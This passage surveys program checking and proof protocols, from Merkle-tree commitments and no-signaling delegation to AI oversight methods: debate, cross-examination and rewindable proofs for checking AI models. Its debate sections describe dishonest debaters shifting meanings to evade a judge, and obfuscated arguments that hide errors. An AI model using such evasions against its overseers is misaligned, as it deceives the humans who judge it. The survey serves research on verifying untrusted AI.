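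Satisfiability has an easy selector, although nobody knows whether it has a checker. Suppose one program outputs that a formula is satisfiable and the other outputs that it is not. The selector uses the first program to build an assignment, one variable at a time, and tests the result. If the assignment works, the formula is satisfiable. If it doesn't, the first program is faulty, so the second is correct and the formula is unsatisfiable. This works even if the faulty program is adaptive, because no program can produce a satisfying assignment for an unsatisfiable formula.

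Hirahara proves that selectors also exist for the complete problems of EXPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time with instant answers to NP questions, including exponentially long ones. Such a computer can find the alphabetically first solution to a NEXP problem by repeatedly asking whether any solution begins with a given string of bits. In outline, the selector uses the methods of Babai and colleagues to test whether an exponentially long solution is valid, and a binary search to find where two such solutions differ. For strings of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, that search takes about 100 steps. EXPᴺᴾ-complete problems have no checkers unless EXPᴺᴾ = NEXP, so under the usual assumptions some problems have selectors but no checkers.

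One correct program among many is also enough. The user asks all of them about x and sorts them into a "yes" group and a "no" group. The selector compares one program from each group, and the user discards the loser. They repeat this until only one group is left. With m programs, a correct one goes through fewer than m comparisons. If the selector errs with probability at most 1/(3m) in each comparison, the correct program remains at the end with probability at least 2/3.

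The user still has to know that one of the programs is correct. Guan and colleagues object to the same assumption in AI debate, a method in which two AI models argue for different answers before a weaker judge. They think checking AI models matters most when nobody knows whether any of them can be trusted.

### Why the checkability of satisfiability is hard to settle

Proving that satisfiability has no checker would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Suppose instead that NP equalled coNP, the class of complements of NP problems. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of its unsatisfiability. Whether such a proof begins with a given string of bits is an NP question, so a checker could translate each such question into a formula, use the program's answers to find the proof bit by bit, and then verify the proof. P ≠ NP remains unproved, although *HOLY SHIT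 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI proofs of other long-sought lower bounds.

Finding a checker for satisfiability requires a new kind of proof for "no" answers, because the known proofs, including the sum method, need a prover that can count satisfying assignments. Mahmoody-Ghidary (2010), in *Studies in the Efficiency and (versus) Security of Cryptographic Tasks*, restates the question in terms of two provers. Satisfiability has a checker exactly when coNP has two-prover proofs whose honest provers are efficient randomized algorithms that can get answers to NP questions.

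Faster algorithms for satisfiability have not settled the matter either. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 and that OpenAI verified the result with the proof checker Lean. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The reported algorithm is faster than that but does not run in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time checker can't use it to solve the formula itself.

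Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, connect the question to the foundations of cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Cryptographers would like to build one whose security follows from the hardness of NP problems alone. The natural way to prove its security would be with a reduction R, an efficient procedure that decides satisfiability with the help of any oracle that inverts the function f on most inputs. In a result obtained jointly with Thomas Holenstein, they show that any such R would yield a checker for satisfiability. Given a program P and a formula, the checker works as follows:

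1. Run P on the formula and store the answer.
2. Use P to build an inverter for f. To find an x with f(x) = y, ask P whether there is one that begins with 0, and continue bit by bit. Each question translates into a formula.
3. Test the inverter by picking random values of x, computing f(x), and asking the inverter for an input that gives the same value. Output BUGGY if it fails too often.
4. Run R on the original formula with this inverter. Output CORRECT if the result agrees with the stored answer, and BUGGY otherwise.

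The checker can do the third step because f is easy to compute, which lets it recognize a correct inverse without help. If R needs an inverter that succeeds on 99% of inputs, a worse one has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. If the inverter is good enough, R gives the right answer even if P has bugs elsewhere.

The fourth step needs a fixed solver. R's guarantee covers only inverters whose answers do not depend on R's coin tosses, and an adaptive program can choose its answers after receiving questions that reveal those coin tosses. It can also invert correctly during the tests and stop doing so afterward.

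Mahmoody and Xiao argue that anyone who found such a reduction would also settle whether satisfiability has a checker, a question that had then been open for over twenty years, so the reduction is probably hard to find with standard techniques. They report that researchers have no widely held belief about the answer. The theorem is not evidence that satisfiability has a checker or that one-way functions do not exist.

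A similar result holds for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Every game of the relevant kind has an equilibrium, and a proposed one is easy to verify. A program that finds equilibria is therefore easy to check, since an answer that none exists is always wrong. By Beigel's theorem, if a randomized procedure could decide satisfiability with the help of such a program, satisfiability would have a checker too.

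Mahmoody and Xiao also show that a user can test a satisfiability program on random formulas if they know roughly what fraction of those formulas are satisfiable. The program must supply an assignment whenever it answers yes, so the only error the user can't catch by checking assignments is a no on a satisfiable formula. Such errors lower the number of valid assignments. Suppose the user knows that between 60% and 65% of random 100-bit formulas are satisfiable, and tests the program on 10,000 of them. A correct program supplies valid assignments for about 60% or more. A program that wrongly answers no on a tenth of all formulas supplies them for about 55% at most. The user rejects any program that supplies them for less than 58.3%.

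Five bits are enough to store the fraction this precisely. If someone could reduce every satisfiability question to random ones of this kind, the test would become a checker that needs only a few such numbers. Earlier researchers used similar counts against provers that remember the questions they are asked. Mahmoody and Xiao note that these researchers had to strongly limit how far the reduction's later questions could depend on earlier answers. Those limits are unnecessary when the program is fixed.

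## Commitments and encrypted queries as substitutes for a fixed solver

A user who questions several copies of a solver has to prevent them from communicating. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, points out that this may be unrealistic, or at least expensive, for a client that sends its work to a cloud server. Cryptographers have tried two ways of making a single adaptive solver behave like a fixed one. The first makes the solver commit to its whole table of answers before it receives any questions. The second encrypts each question separately, so the solver has to answer each one without reading the others.

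### Committing to a table with one short string

A verifier that wants a fixed table could ask the solver to send it, but would then have to receive every entry to read a few. If the solver instead keeps the table and answers questions about it, a dishonest solver can make up each answer when asked. Micali notes in *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) that such a solver may cheat with probability 1.

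Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, avoided both problems with a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short one of, say, 256 bits. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash. Leaving out the steps that keep the proof secret, the protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the solver.
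2. The solver writes out its table and hashes the entries in pairs. It then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one value is left, the root. It sends the root to the verifier.
3. The verifier tosses its coins and sends the positions it wants to read.
4. The solver sends those entries, each with the hashes needed to recompute the root from it. The verifier rejects if any recomputed root differs from the one it received. Otherwise it tests the entries as it would test a written table.

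This arrangement of hashes is a Merkle tree, named after Ralph Merkle. Suppose the table has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the verifier asks for entry 3. The solver sends entries 3 and 2, the hash of entries 0 and 1, and the hash that covers entries 4 to 7. The verifier hashes entries 2 and 3 together, combines the result with the hash for 0 and 1, combines that with the hash for 4 to 7, and compares the outcome with the root. For a table with a billion entries, each answer comes with 30 such values, totaling less than a kilobyte.

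Suppose the solver could open entry 3 as "home" after some questions and as "office" after others. The verifier's two calculations would start from different values and end at the same root, so at some level it must have hashed two different strings to the same result, which is a collision. A solver that can't find a collision therefore can't change an answer after sending the root.

Collisions must exist because each step in the tree turns 512 bits into 256, so an average hash value comes from 2²⁵⁶ different inputs. For a good 256-bit function, though, the best general way to find a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes, or more than ten trillion years at a billion billion hashes per second. A solver with unlimited computing power could find collisions and adapt its answers, so Kilian's guarantee covers only solvers with bounded computing power. Cryptographers call a protocol with this limit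 an argument rather than a proof.

The solver must also send the root before it learns the positions. Otherwise, it could put suitable answers at those positions, leave the rest of the table blank, and pass every time.

The honest solver has to write out the whole table, so commitments are useless for tables of exponential length, such as those for the hardest NEXP problems. Kilian's protocol is for claims in NP, where the honest solver converts a short proof, such as a satisfying assignment, into a somewhat longer table that a verifier can test by reading a few entries.

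### Proofs without a conversation

Micali extended the method to any computation. If a program outputs y on input x after t steps, the solver treats the full record of those steps as the written proof and commits to a table made from it. The solver's work is polynomial in t, while the verifier's grows only with a power of log t. The result certifies that this program produces y on x. It would expose a fault in the hardware or operating system, but not a mistake in the program itself. A program checker is meant to catch such mistakes.

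Micali also removed the need for interaction. The solver applies a second hash function to the root and uses the output as the verifier's coin tosses, which determine the positions the verifier would have asked for. It then sends the root and the opened entries as a single string. The solver can't fit its table to the questions, because any change to the table changes the root and therefore the questions.

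But without a conversation, the solver can keep trying in private. In a conversation, a solver with a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing gets one attempt. In private, it can alter an entry, compute the new root and check whether it can pass the new questions, and after a few trillion attempts it will probably succeed. Micali therefore includes a security parameter k, which the user sets high enough that about 2ᵏ attempts are infeasible. Acceptable proofs of false claims may still exist, but no feasible search will find one.

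Micali proves this for an ideal hash function, called a random oracle, whose outputs are independent random strings. It is only a conjecture that a real hash function can take its place. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed artificial algorithms that behave very differently with a random oracle than with any real hash function. Their result doesn't show that Micali's system fails in this way.

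A solver with limited power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any claim in EXP, whereas an unlimited adaptive prover can do so only for claims in PSPACE. According to Micali, the verifier can safely accept more claims from the limited solver because that solver is less able to deceive it.

### A broader kind of checker for satisfiability

Micali used these proofs to revise the definition of a program checker. If P ≠ NP, every fast program for satisfiability is wrong on some formulas, so a checker in Blum's sense may output BUGGY every time without examining the user's formula. Micali showed that these useless checkers exist if satisfiability has any checker and one-way functions exist. The useless checker first tests whether the program can invert a one-way function on a random value. No fast program can do this, so the checker outputs BUGGY and stops. But a user who already knows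 that the program has faults wants to know whether its answer on their formula is right.

Micali's checker works with fast programs that either supply a satisfying assignment or answer no. It also needs the description of some algorithm D that always decides satisfiability correctly, however slowly. Given a formula F, it works as follows:

1. Run the program on F. If it supplies an assignment that works, F is satisfiable.
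2. If the program answers no, write a second formula G. It is satisfiable exactly when some short string would pass as a computationally sound proof that D answers no on F.
3. Run the program on G. If it supplies an assignment that works, convert that into the short proof, which is evidence that F is unsatisfiable.
4. If it answers no again, report that the program is wrong.

At least one of the two formulas is always satisfiable. If F is unsatisfiable, D answers no on it, so a valid proof exists and G is satisfiable. Two "no" answers therefore show that the program made a mistake. If F is satisfiable, a proof that D answers no would be a proof of a false claim. Such a proof may exist, but a fast program has almost no chance of finding it.

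The checker never runs D, which may take exponential time. D limits how hard the second question can be. If F is unsatisfiable, one can solve G by running D on F and writing down the proof, which takes time polynomial in D's running time on F. So when the program's first "no" is right, the checker doesn't reject it for failing on a much harder formula.

This checker does not need a fixed solver. The verifier can test an assignment for either formula itself, and if the program answers "no" to both, at least one answer is wrong, even if the program chose the second after seeing the first. But the solver must be fast, because a program that runs for exponential time might find a proof of a false claim. Blum's definition covers every program, so his question about satisfiability remains open. Micali's result also depends on the conjecture about replacing the random oracle, because the checker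 has to express the proof verifier's computation as a formula, and a random oracle has no short description that the formula could include.

### Encrypting each question under its own key

Kilian's protocol needs four messages, and Micali's needs only one but relies on an ideal hash function. In 2000 Aiello and co-authors suggested a two-message protocol based on a proof with several separate provers. The verifier prepares one question for each prover, encrypts each under a different key and sends them all to one solver. Kalai credits Biehl and co-authors with proposing the same idea slightly earlier.

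The solver has to answer questions it can't read. One tool for this is private information retrieval, which lets a user read a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. Another is fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The solver runs each prover's program on the corresponding encrypted question and gets an encrypted answer. The verifier decrypts the answers with its keys and applies the original test.

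The method seems to have the same effect as asking each question in a separate room. While the solver works on one question, it can't read the others. They might as well be encryptions of zero, which the solver could have made itself. Aiello and co-authors hoped to get short two-message arguments for all of NP this way, but Dwork, Naor and Rothblum report in *Spooky Interaction and its Discontents* that such arguments "proved elusive".

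Dwork had already found the gap with other co-authors. Encryption prevents any answer from revealing another question, but the proof is sound only under the stronger condition that each answer depends on its own question alone.

The alibi example, with its two places for three hours, shows the difference. This time the detective sends one encrypted hour to A and another to B, and both are run by the same solver. If the hours are the same, the places must match. If the hours differ, the places must differ. Suppose the solver could produce these answers:

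- A says "home" or "office" with probability ½ each, whatever the hour.
- B gives the same place as A if the two hours are the same, and the other place if they are not.

These answers always pass. But B's answer on its own is also "home" with probability ½, whichever hours the detective chose. Neither answer reveals anything about the other question, so the pair is no-signaling.

No fixed tables could produce these answers. A and B would need identical tables to agree whenever their hours are the same, and a table with only two places for three hours must give the same place for two of the hours. The best pair of tables passes on seven of the nine possible pairs of hours.

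To prove the encryption method sound, one would try to turn any successful cheat into an attack on the encryption. Here an attacker who holds A's key and decrypts A's answer sees only a fair coin toss and learns nothing about B's hour. The attack fails, so the security of the encryption does not rule out the cheat. This does not mean that a solver can always carry out the cheat on encrypted questions. But in 2016 Dodis and co-authors constructed an encryption scheme and a multi-prover proof for which a solver can cheat in this way, so the combination accepts false claims.

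### Proofs that are sound against no-signaling solvers

Kalai, Raz and Rothblum changed the proof instead of the encryption. If a proof with several provers is sound even when the provers' answers are only required to be no-signaling, then the encrypted version is sound against any solver that can't break the encryption. *Delegation for Bounded Space* first made this connection, but its verifier's running time grows with the memory the computation uses. *How to Delegate Computations* (2013; conference version 2014) removed that dependence.

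For a computation with t steps on an input of length n, the number of provers in the proof grows as a power of log t. The provers run in time polynomial in t, and the verifier takes about n times a power of log t steps. Once the queries are encrypted, one solver answers for all the provers in a single exchange.

The encryption has to be stronger than usual. The proof by Kalai and colleagues tolerates only negligible departures from the no-signaling condition, and a departure can be too large for the proof even if no fast test would notice it. To rule out such departures, they need encryption that resists an attacker with enough time to go through every possible combination of answers, so they assume that breaking it takes nearly exponential time.

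The no-signaling condition allows a solver more freedom than separate rooms do, so the verifier can establish fewer claims. With enough no-signaling provers, the verifier can handle exactly the problems in EXP, compared with PSPACE for one adaptive prover and NEXP for a fixed table. Kalai reports that Ito showed that, with two no-signaling provers, the verifier can handle only problems in PSPACE.

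EXP is the limit because finding the best no-signaling strategy is easier than finding the best table. A no-signaling strategy consists of exponentially many probabilities, one for each combination of answers to each combination of questions. The no-signaling condition is a set of linear equations in these probabilities, and the chance of acceptance is also linear in them, so linear programming can find the maximum chance in exponential time. In a table, each entry must be a single answer, and no exponential-time method is known for finding the best combination of entries.

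The method therefore covers deterministic computations, but not every claim that a solution exists. When Kalai wrote in 2018, researchers had extended it to such claims only when checking a solution takes little memory. Verification is also private, because only someone with the decryption keys can read the answers, whereas anyone can verify Micali's single-message proofs.

### Computations that consult a human or a database

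The methods so far assume that the verifier has a complete description of the computation. Chen and colleagues (July 2026) allow the computation to query an oracle, which is a human or a database whose workings nobody can write down. The solver and the verifier can both query the oracle, but the goal is for the verifier to make far fewer queries than the whole computation does. Their protocols use one solver, unlike AI debate, and that solver may be dishonest and adaptive.

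Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such protocol can work for every computation. For example, suppose the output is whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgments is odd. One wrong judgment reverses the output, so the verifier would have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust. A computation that asks the oracle ℓ questions is ε-robust if changing up to εℓ of the answers never changes the output. When later questions depend on earlier answers, one changed answer may lead to different follow-up questions. The answers to those questions count as changed only if they differ from the oracle's correct answers. With a million questions and ε = 1%, the output must stay the same whichever 10,000 answers are wrong.

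Their most efficient protocol for robust computations builds on Kilian's:

1. The solver runs the whole computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the root of a Merkle tree over the list.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it has a list with this root, and that the computation asks exactly these questions and gives the claimed output if the listed answers are right.
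3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions in the list, and the solver opens them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

The second step takes the answers from the list, so it involves no oracle. It must show that the solver actually has such a list, because many lists share the same root and showing only that a suitable one exists would prove little.

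If the claimed output is false, by robustness more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. With ε = 1%, a verifier that checks 200 answers misses all the wrong ones with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking about 1,400 brings this below one in a million. These bounds are the same whether the computation has a million questions or a billion.

Two other protocols for robust computations hold even against solvers with unlimited computing power. One is for computations whose questions do not depend on earlier answers. The other covers d levels of questions, each depending on answers from the levels before, and replaces the Merkle root with the checksums mentioned earlier, which come from error-correcting codes. Two different lists have different checksums if both are within a certain number of changes of the same list, so a checksum identifies a list once the verifier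 knows roughly what it should contain.

The first level's questions depend only on the input, so the verifier can determine what they should be and then work upward. But the checksum's length grows with the number of changes it has to cover. With a million questions and ε = 1%, each checksum has tens of thousands of symbols, while a Merkle root has 256 bits.

The table compares the resources the protocols use, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the overhead of the cryptography. D is the computation's depth, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The first two protocols err with probability at most 2^(−σ).

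| Protocol | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level of questions | Any solver | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, d levels, checksums | Any solver | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, Merkle tree | Bounded solvers | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle, polynomial commitments | Bounded solvers | 1 | log n | n |

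With ℓ = 1,000,000, ε = 1% and D = 1,000, the term εℓD is 10 million. That may be acceptable if human judgment is the scarce resource, because the number of questions the human must answer does not depend on ℓ.

### How demanding robustness is

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that one mistaken judgment could reverse would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

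Simple repetition doesn't help with Chen and colleagues' own example of a legal contract if one bad passage makes the whole contract unacceptable. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one. Three wrong judgments about the same passage can change the verdict, so the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same only if at most two of the 5,000 answers change. That makes ε = 1/2,500, and the verifier has to check 2/ε = 5,000 answers, as many as the full computation asks for. Repetition protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest solver can concentrate its false answers on one passage. A verdict based on the proportion of good passages would be much more robust, unless the proportion is close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues leave open which real tasks satisfy the condition and how to formalize the use of redundancy.

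The verifier can also reject an honest solver whose errors the computation would tolerate, because it rejects if even one sampled answer differs from the oracle's. Suppose an honest AI model predicts human judgments and is wrong on 0.5% of questions. An output with ε = 1% would tolerate these errors, but the model would fail the 200 checks about 63% of the time. A verifier could allow a few mismatches if it took a larger sample.

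The definition still assumes that the oracle is a fixed function, with one answer to each question. A human expert who judges the same passage differently on different days does not satisfy this assumption, and an honest solver could fail because the expert changed their mind.

### One question to a low-degree oracle

The fourth protocol requires the oracle's answers to be the values of a low-degree polynomial O over a finite field, but it does not require robustness. The solver commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers. G(i) is the i-th question in the computation, and F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z. A polynomial commitment works like a Merkle root, but it also enforces a maximum degree and lets the solver prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses.

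For a small example modulo 101, let O(q) = q², and let the computation query 3 and then 5. The honest polynomials are G(z) = 2z + 1 and F(z) = (2z + 1)² = 4z² + 4z + 1, which gives the right answers, F(1) = 9 and F(2) = 25. To change the second answer to 26, the solver could instead commit to F(z) = 4z² + 5z, which still gives 9 at z = 1 but gives 26 at z = 2.

The verifier picks a random point, say 10. The solver has to open G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 450, which is 46 modulo 101. The verifier queries the oracle at 21, gets 441, which is 37 modulo 101, and rejects. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two of the 101 points, so any false F of that degree passes the check with probability at most 2/101.

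In the full protocol, the solver also uses Kilian's method to prove that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. If the computation has S gates and the oracle has degree d, a false F passes the random test with probability at most Sd divided by the size of the field. With a billion gates, degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ field elements, this probability is less than one in 10²⁷. One question to the oracle is enough, because changing a single answer changes F almost everywhere.

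Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, so Chen and colleagues suggest the web as a possible oracle. But the verifier's one question is usually about a point that corresponds to no actual entry, and a human expert couldn't answer it. Computing the polynomial's value there takes a weighted sum over the whole database, so the verifier needs a trusted party to do it.

The security of these polynomial commitments depends on the short integer solution problem being hard. Given random vectors modulo some number, the problem is to find small integer coefficients, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the vectors zero. The security of the Merkle trees depends on hash collisions being hard to find. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard.

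Guan and colleagues question whether AI oversight should rely on assumptions of this kind when AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny. They cite the reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a subexponential algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that works only if the refutation is correct. Many digital signatures are secure only if these logarithms are hard to compute. Neither result attacks hash functions or the short integer solution problem. Their protocol for robust computations uses no cryptography, because the verifier restores the model to a saved state before each question instead of asking it for a commitment.

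## Separate copies and restored states of an AI model

People who run an AI model on their own computers have more control over it than customers of a cloud service do. They can run several copies without connecting them, and save the model's state and restore it later. AI oversight researchers first used this control to strengthen debate between two models, and then to check a single model without relying on an honest opponent.

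### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models defend different answers to a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the model the judge picks as the winner. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but an opponent can point out the exact step where an argument goes wrong, which should make a false answer harder to defend than a true one.

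Suppose a debater is again asked whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgments is odd, and gives the wrong answer. Its opponent asks whether the number is odd in each half of the list. If the two replies are consistent with the wrong answer, at least one of them is also wrong, and the opponent asks about that half next. After 20 rounds the debaters disagree about a single judgment, which the human can make. Without an opponent, the verifier would have to check all million judgments.

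Irving, Christiano and Amodei modeled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and showed that debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE. A single adaptive prover can convince a verifier of the same claims, but Guan and colleagues point out that only the debate result still holds when the computation consults a person or a database. The single-prover result fails because the sum-checking method evaluates a formula at numbers such as 5 and 3, although its variables stand for true and false, and a person cannot judge an input that is neither.

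The halving works here because a claim about half the list fits in one bit. For most computations, the debaters would have to describe the computer's whole memory at the halfway point. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, the debaters can only describe it vaguely, and a dishonest debater can decide later what the description meant.

### Questioning an earlier copy

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe running into this problem at OpenAI in 2019. People played the debaters and argued about physics puzzles. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

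One puzzle was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If the opponent challenged the increase in displacement, the debater said "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the opponent challenged the spill, the debater said it meant the ice and the air together. No single meaning supported both claims, but the debater could defend either one by choosing the meaning after hearing which claim the opponent would attack.

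The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent. The copy is restored to the moment just after the opponent wrote the disputed words, so it has seen nothing of the later debate. The question and the answer may each have at most 200 characters. A debater may put the same question to several copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

In one of the team's examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, counting three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The opponent asks a copy of the debater whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the argument counts 5 twice, and if it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7. The copy must answer without knowing which part of the argument the opponent will attack, and either answer exposes a mistake. If different copies give different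 answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested using a partner instead, though they had not tested this. Each debater's partner leaves the room before the debate. When an answer looks suspicious, the partner of the debater who gave it comes back, reads the debate only up to the disputed words, and answers the same question. The opponent's partner then tries to tell which answer came from the person who had not read the rest, and a correct guess wins the debate for the opponent's team. A reader of the post objected that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always make this challenge, since a blind guess is right half the time.

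### From PSPACE to NEXP

Suppose a debater claims a false output for a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the judge can read. The opponent can question copies of the debater restored to the moment just after that claim, asking each copy only one question, such as "what is bit i of the memory at step k?" If the copies answer consistently, their answers form a table with one entry for every i and k.

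That table has to begin with the correct input and end with the false output, so it must break the computer's rules somewhere. The opponent finds such a place and asks copies about the few bits involved, and the judge checks a single step. If the debater later claims that one of those bits was different, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer.

Random answers don't help the dishonest debater much. If copies answer 0 to some question 60% of the time and 1 otherwise, ten copies give at least one 0 and one 1 with probability above 99%, and the judge sees a contradiction. If they answer 0 nearly every time, the opponent can treat 0 as the entry in the table.

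To cover NEXP, the table must also contain the exponentially long solution the debater claims to have. If a solution exists, an honest debater can answer every question from it, and the opponent has no error to show. If none exists, every possible table contains an error.

A verifier that can rely on an opponent's knowledge needs much less mathematics than one working alone. In the alibi example, a detective with two questions may catch the flaw in a written alibi only a third of the time. An opponent can expose it every time by questioning three copies of the suspect, one about each hour, and showing the judge two answers that name the same place. Without an opponent, random questions would probably miss an error in a long table, so the verifier has to extend the table to a polynomial, which spreads each error over many entries.

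Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP and link to a separate proof. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, uses the same result in a comparison of several proposals for training AI models. By his definition, a proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer. This requires several idealizations:

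- The human can reliably solve every problem in P, and none beyond it.
- The models can be arbitrarily powerful.
- The human can consult the models during training, and each consultation counts as a single step.
- Training produces a model that is optimal, given the human's strategy.

The last assumption matters most, because the human does not verify the answer to a NEXP problem and has reason to believe it only if the model is known to be optimal. If the human could rely only on what a polynomial-time algorithm can verify directly, debate would reach NP instead of PSPACE.

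In the comments, one reader argued that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P in practice, so nobody can build the optimal debaters, and arguments about them would not show that real debaters are safe. Hubinger replied that the proofs are something like analogies, which help in comparing how powerful the proposals are in theory. On that reading, the step from PSPACE to NEXP is a reason to expect cross-examination to help, but it doesn't give an error rate for any trained debater.

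### Debaters with limited abilities

Barnes and colleagues also doubted that training with cross-examination would settle on one strategy. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree but its opponent cannot predict them. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members make different moves. Partners who choose at random make different moves two times out of three, and if they follow a rule so that their moves match, the other team can work out the rule and beat them. Barnes and colleagues thought this game has no equilibrium, so training might keep moving from one strategy to the next.

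The honest debater may also be unable to find the error. Suppose the question is whether any 20-bit string satisfies some condition, and exactly one does. The honest debater has an indirect argument that such a string exists but does not know which it is. The dishonest debater claims that neither half of the possible strings contains one. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge in every round, so it reaches the right string about once in a million debates. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater's answers consistent, but neither debater knows which answer is false.

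Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, is designed to avoid it but gives up the direct exchange of counterarguments. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes all these debate protocols, including cross-examination, as insufficient in at least some way. It asks researchers to find a way to restore counterarguments and cross-examination without the obfuscated arguments problem, perhaps with techniques from proofs with several provers.

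### Restoring one solver before each question

In Guan and colleagues' rewindable interactive proofs (October 2026), the verifier asks all the questions, without a second debater, and can restore the solver to an earlier state at any time.

Let x be the input and ρ₁, ρ₂, … the verifier's messages. A deterministic prover's next-message function P gives its reply P(x, ρ₁, …, ρⱼ) to the last message in any history ρ₁, …, ρⱼ. In an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier follows a single history, adding one message at a time. In a rewindable proof, the verifier may ask for the reply to any history it chooses. With a real program, it does this by restoring a snapshot taken after the first j − 1 messages and then sending ρⱼ.

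An adaptive solver is a fixed function of the whole conversation. If the verifier restores the solver to its starting state before every question q, the conversation no longer includes the earlier questions and answers, so all the answers come from the single function F(q) = P(x, q).

A single adaptive program can therefore take the place of the fixed program in Blum and Kannan's checkers. Self-correction also works again, because a restored solver has no record of the first question and so cannot subtract it from the second. If the solver counts its questions, each restore resets the counter to zero. If the user tests and uses the same snapshot, the solver has the same error rate in both, and the original bound for the majority vote applies. Separate machines do not guarantee this, because each can remember its own earlier questions.

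The snapshot must include the solver's random numbers, or at least a way to regenerate them. If it does, a cheating prover gains nothing from randomness, just as it gains nothing by filling in a table of answers at random.

### Why the answers form fixed strings

Some protocols require more than returning to the start. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover writes a long string, the verifier sends a random message, the prover writes another string that depends on that message, and so on. The verifier reads only a few positions in each string. Many practical proof systems have this structure because it lets both sides work quickly, but the strings are too long to send.

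Guan and colleagues turn any proof of this kind into a rewindable one:

1. Whenever the original prover would write a string, the solver fixes that string without sending it, and the verifier saves the solver's state.
2. To read position q of the j-th string, the verifier restores the state it saved for that string and sends q. The solver replies with one symbol.
3. The verifier restores the same state again before reading another position.
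4. To continue the conversation, it restores the latest saved state and sends its next random message. The solver has no trace of which positions the verifier has read.

The proof that this is safe is short. Suppose the claim is false, and let P̃ be the next-message function of any cheating solver. The verifier sends ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁ before the j-th string. For every position q, define

sⱼ(q) = P̃(x, ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁, q).

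This gives a string sⱼ with a definite symbol at each position, even if the solver never computes most of those symbols. The string depends only on messages that the verifier sent before sⱼ was due, so a cheating prover in the original proof could have written out all of sⱼ at that point.

Every symbol the verifier gets from the restored solver is the corresponding symbol of sⱼ. So for each sequence of coin tosses, the verifier reads the same symbols it would have read in the original proof and makes the same decision. Its chance of accepting a false claim is therefore no higher than before. This holds regardless of the solver's computing power or the number of positions the verifier reads.

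If the detective could restore the improvising suspect to his state before the questioning each time he asked a question, the suspect would hear every question as the first and always answer "home". His best chance of passing would be two thirds, the same as with a written alibi, instead of the 5/6 he has with a friend in another room.

Guan and colleagues also show that one restorable solver can replace any number of separate provers. The verifier keeps a separate history for each prover and labels its messages with the prover's number. To get an answer from prover 3, for example, the verifier restores the solver and gives it only the messages for prover 3. The soundness error stays the same. Two separate provers are enough for every problem in NEXP, so one restorable solver is also enough.

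### Checking a robust computation

The main theorem concerns robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The solver claims an output, and the verifier checks it as follows:

1. The solver runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including the oracle's answers. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code and fixes the encoded string.
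2. The verifier uses an interactive oracle proof to test that this string is close to the encoding of a valid record, in which the listed answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks (ln 6)/ε random oracle questions, rounded up, or all of them if there are fewer. With the solver's help, it recovers each question and its listed answer from the encoded string.
4. It puts the same questions to the oracle, and rejects if any answer differs.

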